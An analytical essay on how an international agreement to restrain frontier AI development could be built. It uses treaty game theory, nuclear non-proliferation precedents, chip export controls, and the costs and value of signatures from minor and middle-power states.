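A report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives an example with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each gets a net benefit of 3,800 if every country considers only itself, and 20,000 if all ten act in their common interest. But only three countries would stay in an agreement. Those three get 4,600 each, while the seven outsiders get 6,200 each and do much less to cut pollution. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining, so it's better off outside. The agreement achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

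A simpler model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) makes the reason easier to see. Suppose 101 countries can each contribute at a cost of 100, and each contribution is worth 1 to every country. If all contribute, each gains 1. If one leaves, the other 100 gain nothing by continuing, so they can believably threaten to stop. A country that left would then lose its gain of 1, so every country stays.

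Now let each contribution be worth 2. Each country then gains 102 from full cooperation, far more than before. But if one leaves, the others still gain 100 each by carrying on, so their threat to stop fails, and the leaver gets 200 without contributing. A stable agreement could include only about half the countries. Barrett concludes that nearly 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the gains from it are small.

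Barrett's result, which looks discouraging for AI because the gains from cooperation could be enormous, assumes identical countries that each contribute to a common good. Minor states contribute no restraint that matters, so the relevant number of countries is nearer ten than 190, which leaves more room for a serious agreement. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had four members, as a success.

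With AI, a single outsider can also cause the whole disaster, whereas a polluter that stays out of a treaty only withholds its own share of the effort. This makes a deal between the two leaders easier to sustain. If the danger is common to every programme, a leader that stops alone does not reduce it, so both know the deal would collapse if either left.

The same threat doesn't work against an entrant. If both leaders have stopped and an entrant with 5% odds starts a programme, the risk of catastrophe rises from zero to 0.5%. If the leaders resumed their own programmes to punish it, they would raise the risk to between 10% and 19%. They might resume anyway for fear of being overtaken, a motive that Barrett's model leaves out. Otherwise, the entrant can expect them to stay stopped, so the agreement needs payments or penalties aimed at the entrant.

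AI also differs from the atmosphere in that a coalition can withhold some benefits from outsiders. Outsiders would still share in a lower risk of catastrophe, but the coalition can refuse to sell them chips. The Montreal Protocol similarly banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that such sanctions make each country want to join once enough others have.

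### When payments bring in more countries

Barrett doubts that money can do the same. He finds that side payments alone have almost no effect on what a self-enforcing agreement can achieve, because countries can avoid paying just as they can avoid cutting pollution. In the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid poor ones to phase out harmful chemicals, and the hard part then became getting the rich countries to pay.

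Barrett's *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) identifies an important exception, in which strong differences between countries allow payments to widen participation. If countries are similar, each possible payer can refuse to join and ask to be paid instead, as in the coalition that Hoel and Schneider describe. Strong differences settle who pays, because a country that gains almost nothing from an agreement won't join without payment, while one that gains a great deal can't convincingly claim the same.

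Finus and McGinty (2015) claim to reverse Barrett's finding that agreements achieve little when cooperation matters most. In their model, differences between countries can help an agreement succeed.

For AI, the largest differences are between the leading states and the minor ones, whose restraint isn't worth much money. Most of the plausible entrants are rich, and several have their own reasons to fear a catastrophe, so Canada or France could either pay or be paid. The condition is more likely to hold for an entrant whose government clearly doubts the danger, because nobody expects it to contribute.

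### Two tiers for AI

An AI agreement could copy the nuclear arrangement by offering a basic tier open to every state. A state that joined would promise restraint and report any large cluster. In return, it would get model access and technical help worth a little more than the $10 million it spends on complying. This would cost the buyers about $1.5 billion for the 150 minor states. Those states' restraint averts nothing for now, so the buyers would need another reason to spend even this much, such as gaining diplomatic support or help with enforcement.

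States above a threshold would have to negotiate separately. The threshold should be based on something outsiders can observe, such as a country's stock of advanced chips or the electrical power of its data centres. If the eight entrants and ten similar states were above it, the buyers could inspect all 18 before offering a price. They would save $20 billion for each state they identified as a non-entrant. Verdier does not need this step because he assumes everyone already knows what compliance costs each state.

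He also assumes that every state's restraint is worth the same to the buyers, which makes the most expensive states the worst purchases. In AI, the expensive states tend to be the dangerous ones. An entrant with 10% odds asks for $70 billion, but removing it is worth about $780 billion to the buyers if a catastrophe would cost them $100 trillion. On those figures, every entrant is worth paying its minimum price. The buyers would exclude only states that no payment could satisfy or whose promises nobody believed.

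Exclusion would also have to achieve more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Verdier assumes that arms races are local, so Brazil worries about an Argentine bomb much more than a North Korean one. An AI catastrophe might not stay local, and punishing an excluded state without stopping its programme would leave most of the danger in place.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a treaty that uses the supply of advanced chips in roughly this way. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier development and check whether states enforced them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members could export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Those states could still host regulated frontier training, so the treaty would require less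 of them than a promise not to build frontier AI.

The agreement applies the same rule to every country, but the rule affects few of them, so in effect it sorts states into tiers without naming any. Belfield cites an estimate that the rule covers less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A country that buys only ordinary chips would hardly notice it, while one planning a frontier cluster would need the agency's approval.

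Only a few governments would have to cooperate, since chip production depends on companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A state outside the treaty couldn't rely on stockpiled chips for long, because each generation soon becomes obsolete.

Belfield would introduce the scheme gradually. Suppliers would first give each chip a unique identity and record every transfer in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. They would then assign responsibility for each chip to its current holder and allow random audits. Later chips would have security features built in. Members would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the last phase.

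Some of those security features would suit a two-tier offer. One limits how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody can join them into a cluster large enough for frontier training. Members could sell such chips to countries they wouldn't trust with ordinary ones, which would make computing power a safer inducement for the basic tier. Another feature would let chips begin a frontier training run only after several parties had approved it. An entrant could then keep a large data centre on its own soil but couldn't use it for frontier training without that approval. Belfield says neither feature is ready for general use, and he expects the engineering to take time.

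He admits that the agreement could attract the same criticism as the NPT, that it unfairly divides countries into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import many advanced chips but had no effective frontier AI regulation when he wrote, and he thinks they "could chafe" at limits on their access.

In Verdier's terms, the Gulf states probably belong in the middle group, which needs private deals. Belfield's proposal would give them access to chips if they comply, but they already buy those chips, so they may see the offer more as a threat than a benefit. A separate deal could add something new, such as guaranteed deliveries for ten years or a share in running the agency.

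If the Gulf governments get no such deal, they have the money to look for other suppliers. Belfield expects export limits to encourage smuggling, training methods that need fewer chips, and new chip industries, though he thinks smuggling is minor and new industries are years away at least. He also thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely. If China could eventually make competitive chips in large numbers, it could sell them to states the agency had rejected, much as European companies sold nuclear plants after 1977. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would also be much less effective if frontier training no longer needed large clusters.

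### Building up to the threshold

Any arrangement that pays capable states more gives other states a reason to build capability to get paid. Verdier's model can't capture this because it holds each state's cost of compliance fixed. A threshold strengthens the incentive for states just below it, since a little construction could bring them a much larger offer.

Suppose the second tier starts at 100 megawatts of data-centre power. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, reaching the threshold costs $3 billion. If a state expects an offer of $20 billion, building pays whenever the chance of getting the offer is above 15%, even if the data centre earns nothing. With a threshold of one gigawatt, construction would cost $30 billion, more than the payment, but a state could get much closer to the frontier before anyone offered it a deal.

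Penalties on states outside the treaty make it less tempting to build a data centre in the hope of being paid for restraint. If a $15 billion penalty cuts the payment to $5 billion, a 100-megawatt data centre pays for itself only when the chance of an offer is above 60%.

The buyers could also set a cut-off date, like the NPT's 1967 date for nuclear powers. They might negotiate only over data centres that states had built or ordered before the talks became public. States that built later would face penalties and get no offer. But other governments may expect the buyers to give in, as with a promise never to pay for half-finished programmes.

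### Unequal terms that others will hear about

States in the basic tier may ask why a neighbour with a large data centre gets billions. The NPT avoided some of this trouble by giving every state without a bomb the same text and leaving defence guarantees to separate agreements. Foreign aid is split in a similar way. Verdier reports that at most about a third goes through multilateral bodies, which apply common rules to all recipients. Donors give the rest directly and favour countries useful to them. Recipient governments complain about this but still accept both kinds of aid.

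If states demanded equal treatment in the private deals as well, the effect could resemble the most-favoured-nation rule in trade agreements. Under that rule, a country that lowers a tariff for one partner must lower it for all the others. Suppose seven entrants ask for $20 billion each and an eighth asks for $70 billion. Separate deals would cost $210 billion, but a similar rule would raise the total to $560 billion. The rule might also help the buyers bargain. The eighth state would have trouble insisting on its price, because everyone would know that paying it added $420 billion to the $140 billion cost of the other seven deals.

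The buyers might prefer to keep the terms secret, but that would be difficult. A payment of $20 billion usually needs a legislature's approval, Belfield's proposed registry would record large chip shipments, and a defence guarantee deters attackers only if they know about it.

Secret terms would also be harder to enforce, because other governments can't judge whether a state has broken terms they have never seen. Maggi argues that the World Trade Organization, which can't enforce agreements directly, can help by verifying violations and informing other governments, so that a violator's reputation suffers with all of them.

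If the terms are public, an entrant that is still negotiating can wait to see what the others get. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argued that the prospect of a long relationship makes an agreement easier to enforce but also gives states a reason to bargain harder and delay, since they may be bound by the terms for years. Shorter agreements would reduce that incentive, but each renewal would reward entrants that had kept their programmes ready to restart. The buyers could instead negotiate with all eight at once and close the talks on a fixed date. That would make waiting less useful, but it would also let the entrants agree on a common price.

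## What many minor signatories might add

In the worked example, 150 minor states would sign for $1.5 billion in total, and none of them would have built frontier AI otherwise. Paying them can be worthwhile only for their *coalition value*, which is what a state's membership adds to an agreement beyond ruling out a frontier programme of its own. A member might turn away foreign companies looking for an unregulated place to build, or control something the AI industry needs. It might add to the pressure on the leading states or make the agreement look more legitimate. It might also become able to build frontier AI later, when its early promise could matter more than it does today. Some minor states offer a good deal of coalition value, but many offer hardly any.

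### Closing havens

A ban in the leading states would give their companies and researchers a reason to go elsewhere. MIRI, whose draft agreement would halt frontier development, argues that states outside the agreement create problems for members even when those states have no AI ambitions. Members have to pay to monitor them, and at the start there are few members to share the expense. A member could secretly move banned research to an outside state. Researchers could also emigrate. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so even a few emigrants might help their new host a lot. Companies in outside states could also undercut companies bound by the rules, and the bound companies would then lobby their own governments against joining.

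Small states outside an agreement are more plausible havens for banned research than for banned training. A frontier training run needs thousands of advanced chips and a large supply of electricity, which few minor states have and which satellites and chip sales records would probably reveal. A few dozen researchers with sixteen H100 chips, by contrast, could work in almost any city with reliable power.

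The agreement doesn't exist, so nobody knows how many people would move. The draft also has other ways to deal with those who did. Its "do-not-assist" rules would make it illegal for members' citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere. An American who did such research in a non-member state would still be breaking American law. Members would also monitor their own data centres to stop outsiders from renting them for banned work. If these rules worked well, the host's signature would add little, except in the case of people who never intended to go home, because only the host government can deport them or let inspectors into their building.

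Closing some havens may achieve very little while others stay open. Suppose a company could move its research to any of 20 suitable states, and 15 of them sign. The company goes to one of the other five, perhaps at slightly higher cost. With so few havens left, those five can charge more. A government that could earn $100 million a year from a foreign laboratory won't sign for $10 million, so the last havens would cost far more to close than the first. The buyers would have to pay those governments enough or threaten them, and signatures from the 130 minor states that nobody wanted to move to wouldn't help with either.

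The saving on monitoring is more straightforward. If watching an outsider by satellite and other intelligence costs $20 million a year, and inspecting a cooperative member costs $5 million, one signature saves $15 million a year and pays for itself within the first year. But there is almost no saving if the country has no large data centre and no AI researchers, because watching it costs almost nothing whether or not it joins.

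### Chips, machines and minerals

Some states with almost no chance of building frontier AI control inputs that every frontier programme needs. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as necessary partners alongside the United States and China. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, in only a couple of plants, and the Netherlands has ASML. South Korea, which may be a plausible entrant, makes much of the high-bandwidth memory. MIRI thinks that if these countries and the two leaders acted together, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. That is a much larger contribution than most entrants could make by giving up their own programmes.

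But such a state won't sign for $10 million, because complying would also mean losing sales. If joining cost Dutch companies $3 billion, the Netherlands would ask for 300 times as much as an ordinary minor state, even though the two are equally likely to develop frontier AI.

A supplier state could ask for more than compensation for its losses. Forethought advises middle powers with influence over AI to use their place in the supply chain to get American frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments would now consider. Brookings thinks suppliers shouldn't use their position to apply pressure at all, because that would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid.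 But the position helps them even if they never mention it. The leaders could also offer influence. The draft agreement allows its Executive Council to admit states with specific leverage over AI development, and a council seat might be worth more to the Dutch government than a grant.

It's less clear that the leaders need such states to join. American rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so Washington can block some sales even if the supplier's government objects. Where that works, membership adds only what the leaders couldn't otherwise get, such as a record of every chip produced and inspectors in the factories. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would object to its signing as a state, so the coalition might have to admit it in another form, as the World Trade Organization did when it admitted Taiwan as a customs territory.

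States that supply minerals or energy, or whose ports handle the shipments, usually have less leverage because buyers can find alternatives. But competition between the United States and China can still let them demand more for their signatures. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains from minerals to models, had 24 signatories by September 2026. China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan, a large producer of metals and uranium, joined both. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department, which may never have been sent, warning that signatories of Pax Silica can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. As long as both powers want Kazakhstan on their side, it can ask each for something. If they ran an agreement together, Kazakhstan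 would probably lose most of that bargaining power.

### Twenty per cent of the world

Minor states might also together press the leading AI states into restraint. One proposal would have middle powers begin an agreement against superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider's research crossed an agreed line, all members would impose the same penalties, starting with tighter export controls and escalating through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence.

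The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world output and at least 20% of world population. Until then, nobody would have to confront a superpower. After that, each new member would increase the disadvantages of staying outside, and eventually one superpower might join to put pressure on the other.

A long list of signatories could still fall far short of the output threshold. Rodriguez (2019), in *Will the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons affect nuclear deproliferation*, studied 79 supporters of a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Most were low- and middle-income countries, and their median annual output was about $21 billion. At least 40 of them were at or below that figure, so those 40 together produced at most $840 billion, less than 1% of world output at the time. Reaching 20% would have taken more than 800 economies of the median size, about four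 times as many as there are states.

Other combinations do better. These shares use rough figures for 2024 at market exchange rates.

| Possible members | Governments | World output | World population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Mexico, Egypt, the Philippines and DR Congo | 10 | 7% | 22% |
| The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea | 32 | 30% | 9% |
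| The same 32 with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 36 | 33% | 21% |
| The EU and India | 28 | 21% | 23% |

The ten populous countries in the first row easily pass the population threshold but have only a third of the output they need. The rich countries in the second row have enough output but too few people, and adding four populous minor states would make up the difference. Nigeria's signature could therefore be decisive under this rule, although it would add very little to the group's economic weight. A small island state would hardly change either total. The EU and India could meet both thresholds without anyone else, though the EU's 27 governments would first have to agree among themselves.

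Even if the thresholds were met, the pressure might not work. The proposal relies on lost trade, and a leading state that thought superintelligence was a few years away might accept enormous economic losses for a chance of a decisive advantage. It could also put pressure on the members one at a time. Brookings thinks even a modest joint effort by middle powers might lead Washington to put conditions on chip licences and cloud contracts, or to use security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. Penalties for leaving might hold the group together, but a poor country that depended on American aid and European trade would lose something whether it stayed or left.

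Forethought also suggests that middle powers could demand a pause if the United States seemed close to total dominance. It thinks Washington might refuse, since a government that sees little danger would give up a lot by pausing, and it expects the middle powers' leverage to shrink as the American lead grows.

A single large market may matter more than many small ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* defines AI middle powers as places that host no frontier developer but whose market, regulation or regional influence still lets them affect how companies deploy their models. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, suggest that India has this kind of bargaining power, since it was then OpenAI's second-largest market. American companies would notice if India threatened to close its market. But India is also on some lists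 of plausible entrants, so the buyers might need a separate deal with it anyway.

### Norms among states that can't build

A government that could do something may hesitate if enough countries condemn it, even if those countries could never have done it themselves. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) reviews the evidence that this happened with nuclear weapons. One way a treaty can do this is by strengthening officials and citizens within a country who already oppose a weapons programme, as the political scientist Scott Sagan has pointed out. An AI treaty with wide support might likewise help American or Chinese officials who wanted to slow down, although it would be hard to tell afterwards how much it had helped.

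Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt found that the share of the world's states engaged in nuclear weapons activities declined after 1960. They attribute this partly to a new norm, and especially emphasize a 1961 UN resolution, introduced by Ireland, that called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. In their account, countries that became independent afterwards saw not having nuclear weapons as part of being a good member of the international community, while the effect on older states was weaker.

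A serious problem with this evidence is that dozens of colonies became independent in those years, and few of them could have built a bomb. If 20 of 100 states have nuclear activities and 50 new states without any are added, the share drops from 20% to 13%, although no government has changed its mind. The example leaves out the fact that some older states did end their programmes in the same period. But Potter reports that most of 13 country studies on nuclear decisions found little sign that norms alone explained the outcomes. Jacques Hymans, whom Potter also cites, thinks the NPT looks successful mainly because few leaders ever wanted what it prohibits.

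The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a better test, because it has many members and none of them has nuclear weapons. It bans developing, possessing, hosting or threatening to use them, and came into force in 2021. By December 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026). No nuclear-armed state sent observers to the treaty's first review conference that month, but the conference's president, South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo, said the treaty's norms were already affecting those states.

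Rodriguez was pessimistic about the treaty's direct legal effect. In 2019, 40 countries had policies the treaty prohibits, and 39 of them had boycotted the negotiations. The five recognised nuclear powers had jointly declared they would never sign and that the treaty set no new norms. About 70% of its supporters already belonged to regional treaties banning nuclear weapons, and almost all were parties to the NPT. Rodriguez gave a 5% chance that any of the 40 would ratify within five years. She left the treaty's influence on norms for separate research.

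Later figures fit her view of who joins. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) counts 152 states that already act in line with the treaty's prohibitions, 53 of which haven't joined it. All 43 states whose conduct conflicts with the treaty are outside it. Discussion of acquiring nuclear weapons has intensified in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, which are far more able to build them than most of the treaty's members. The treaty has been in force for only five years, a short time to judge a norm, and the nuclear powers might have behaved even worse without it. But so far there is little evidence from the treaty that signatures from states without a capability restrain the states that have it.

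Nuclear-weapon-free zones have had a more definite effect on states outside them. These regional treaties ban nuclear weapons from their members' territory and now cover the entire Southern Hemisphere. The Latin American treaty dates from 1967, five years after the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. It didn't fully bind the region's two most capable states, Argentina and Brazil, until 1994, by which time they had already agreed to inspect each other's facilities. But all five recognised nuclear powers ratified a protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members, though some attached conditions.

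Minor states could help restrain AI development without relying on shame. A region could refuse to host frontier training, including by foreign companies, and in return ask the leading AI states not to build there and not to cut off its access to existing models. For most countries in the region, the value of joining would come from helping to close the whole region to developers trying to avoid restrictions elsewhere.

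### Insurance against cheaper training

A minor state's promise may be worth more than its present chance of building advanced AI suggests, because cheaper training could make it a plausible entrant. The promise is also easier to put into practice early. A country without an AI industry can pass a law, accept inspectors and register its few advanced chips with little objection. Once it has data centres and companies that depend on them, those companies will fight the same rules. Early membership could therefore put the means of enforcement in place before anyone needs them. Potter cites a finding by Philipp Bleek that gives this some support. NPT members were no less likely than other states to start a weapons programme, but those that started one were less likely to finish it.

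Unfortunately, cheaper training also makes the promise easier to break in secret. Scher and colleagues point out that the smallest cluster that inspectors monitor must shrink as fast as the computation needed for a given capability. If that computation keeps falling at its historical rate, their draft's limit of sixteen H100s would have to drop to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. Eventually consumer computers would become dangerous, and it's unclear whether anyone could monitor those. So the promise would become hardest to check at about the time the state had most to gain by breaking it.

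The insurance is therefore worth most if the draft's ban on research partly works. Minor states would mostly stay minor under a perfect ban, so the insurance would never be needed, while monitoring would soon fail if the ban failed completely. Suppose the ban slowed the annual improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3. A 243-fold reduction would then take about 21 years instead of five. Inspections would have time to become routine, and the buyers could see which states were becoming capable and offer them better terms.

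An open withdrawal is easier to deal with than secret cheating. Under the draft, a state that leaves has to spend twelve months helping to dismantle or otherwise neutralise its monitored clusters, and members can still act against it afterwards if it starts a dangerous project. These rules would slow down a state that followed them while leaving, but a government that had decided to race for superintelligence might not follow them.

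This kind of insurance makes most sense for countries with growing wealth, reliable electricity and good engineers, perhaps Vietnam. The smallest states may be so unlikely to become entrants that even a $10 million premium is too high.

### What a long membership list costs

The $10 million covers a minor state's own compliance. The coalition also has to pay to negotiate with the state, process its reports and train its officials. MIRI expects smaller countries to hesitate because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and they have little intelligence infrastructure, so it wants richer members to share the costs and provide technical help. Some of this money might achieve more if the coalition spent it monitoring the few countries with large data centres. Many NPT members took years to bring their inspection agreements into force, and the coalition would need to put real effort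 into getting 150 small administrations to do better.

Payments can also become permanent. A ministry that receives $10 million in the first year will probably budget for the same amount the next year. Paying 150 states that amount annually would cost $30 billion over twenty years, more than the original price of a plausible entrant's restraint. If the buyers stopped paying after the first few years, members might treat their promises as expired.

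A large membership could slow decisions, especially if every member has a veto. If each of 190 members independently had a 1% chance of blocking a decision, it would fail 85% of the time, compared with about 10% for a group of ten. NPT review conferences work by consensus, and the last three have failed, but minor members don't seem to have been to blame. According to The Korea Herald's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears*, the 2015 conference broke down largely because Washington opposed plans for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference mainly because Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant that it occupied. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) describes the 2026 conference as deadlocked over Iran.

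Negotiators seeking broad agreement can weaken a text and still fail to agree, as happened at the 2026 UN nuclear treaty conference. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail* reports that they removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", all concern about North Korea's programme, and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a new limit on their arsenals. Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash* says they avoided naming countries to win wider support. An AI coalition that needed every member's consent could likewise cut the parts of its agreement that applied to the most dangerous programmes.

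Scher and colleagues would avoid most of this by admitting as many countries as possible to their coalition but limiting the number whose consent is needed to change the rules. A technical body could tighten the computing thresholds immediately when delay was dangerous, and the change would last for 30 days unless the Executive Council objected. This should keep decisions fast, but it also weakens the coalition's claim to legitimacy, because the membership of a government without a vote is weaker evidence that the world supports whatever the United States and China decide.

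Finally, a growing list of signatories can look like progress while the danger increases. Norwegian People's Aid reports that 99 states, just over half the world's total, had signed or joined the prohibition treaty by the end of 2025. The same publication estimates that the number of nuclear warheads available for use rose that year for the ninth year running, to 9,745, which is 473 more than in 2017, when governments adopted the treaty. The treaty didn't cause the increase, and its supporters know about the increase, since they published the figures. But anyone who followed only the membership count would have thought things were improving. The Vietnamese diplomat who presided over the 2026 NPT conference made a related point about the NPT, the older treaty, warning that its legitimacy "cannot rest on existence alone", according to The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch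 in New York* (2026).

With AI, the leaders might encourage this mistake. Announcing that 150 countries have renounced frontier development is much easier for them than slowing their own companies, and it could reassure their voters.

### Sharing benefits without buying restraint

The case for helping minor states benefit from AI still stands, because a poor country's claim to help doesn't depend on any promise of restraint. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue for sharing on grounds of fairness and development, and want poorer countries to gain more control over AI as well as more access to it. They acknowledge that countries that provide genetic material for medical research have mostly failed to get the resulting products in return, despite several international agreements. Poorer countries have also been left behind in using space technology, even though the United Nations called for space exploration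 to benefit all humankind. Wiaterek and Snoeij also think that arguments from global justice barely influence what governments decide, so they look for countries with enough bargaining power to make demands.

The strongest reason for linking aid to restraint anyway is that a legislature that won't approve $1.5 billion for development might approve it for a security treaty. Poor countries would be better off with the money, but it could disappear if the treaty collapsed or the buyers realised that the restraint was worth nothing. The treaty would also give the leaders a reason to favour countries with ports or chip factories over those with the greatest need.

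A government could fund aid and restraint payments separately, judging aid programmes by their effect on hospitals, schools or farms and restraint payments by their effect on AI risk. Countries that qualified for both could receive both.

### What would anyone else do differently?

A buyer can test whether a signature has practical value by asking what a leading state or plausible entrant would do differently because the signatory joined. A good answer might be that an American company would lose the site where it planned to move its banned research, or that China would be more willing to stop because inspectors could now count the chips leaving a factory. "It would face stronger international norms" is a weak answer unless someone can say which decision those norms might change.

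A signature should be judged against what would happen without it. If the Netherlands already refused to sell its best machines to an entrant, a treaty repeating that refusal would change nothing for that entrant. It might still reassure the two leaders that the policy would survive the next Dutch election, and that could affect whether they agreed to stop.

Assessing each state's signature separately can give the wrong result, because some signatures only work together. If a company has 20 possible havens, each of the first 19 signatures appears useless, but all 20 would close the route. Nigeria's signature alone would not meet the 20% thresholds, but it could be decisive once the rich countries and a few populous ones have joined. The buyer should therefore look for the smallest group of states that would change something by joining, and compare the cost of the whole group with the value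 of that change.

By this standard, the Latin American zone had practical value, since the nuclear powers made its members a promise they wouldn't otherwise have made. The prohibition treaty hasn't yet changed the nuclear powers' behavior in a comparable way. For a country like Senegal, the practical value of signing would depend on whether anyone wanted to build or do research there, or whether its vote completed a group that mattered. If neither was true, its signature would be a symbol of support, which its government might be glad to give without asking for anything in return.
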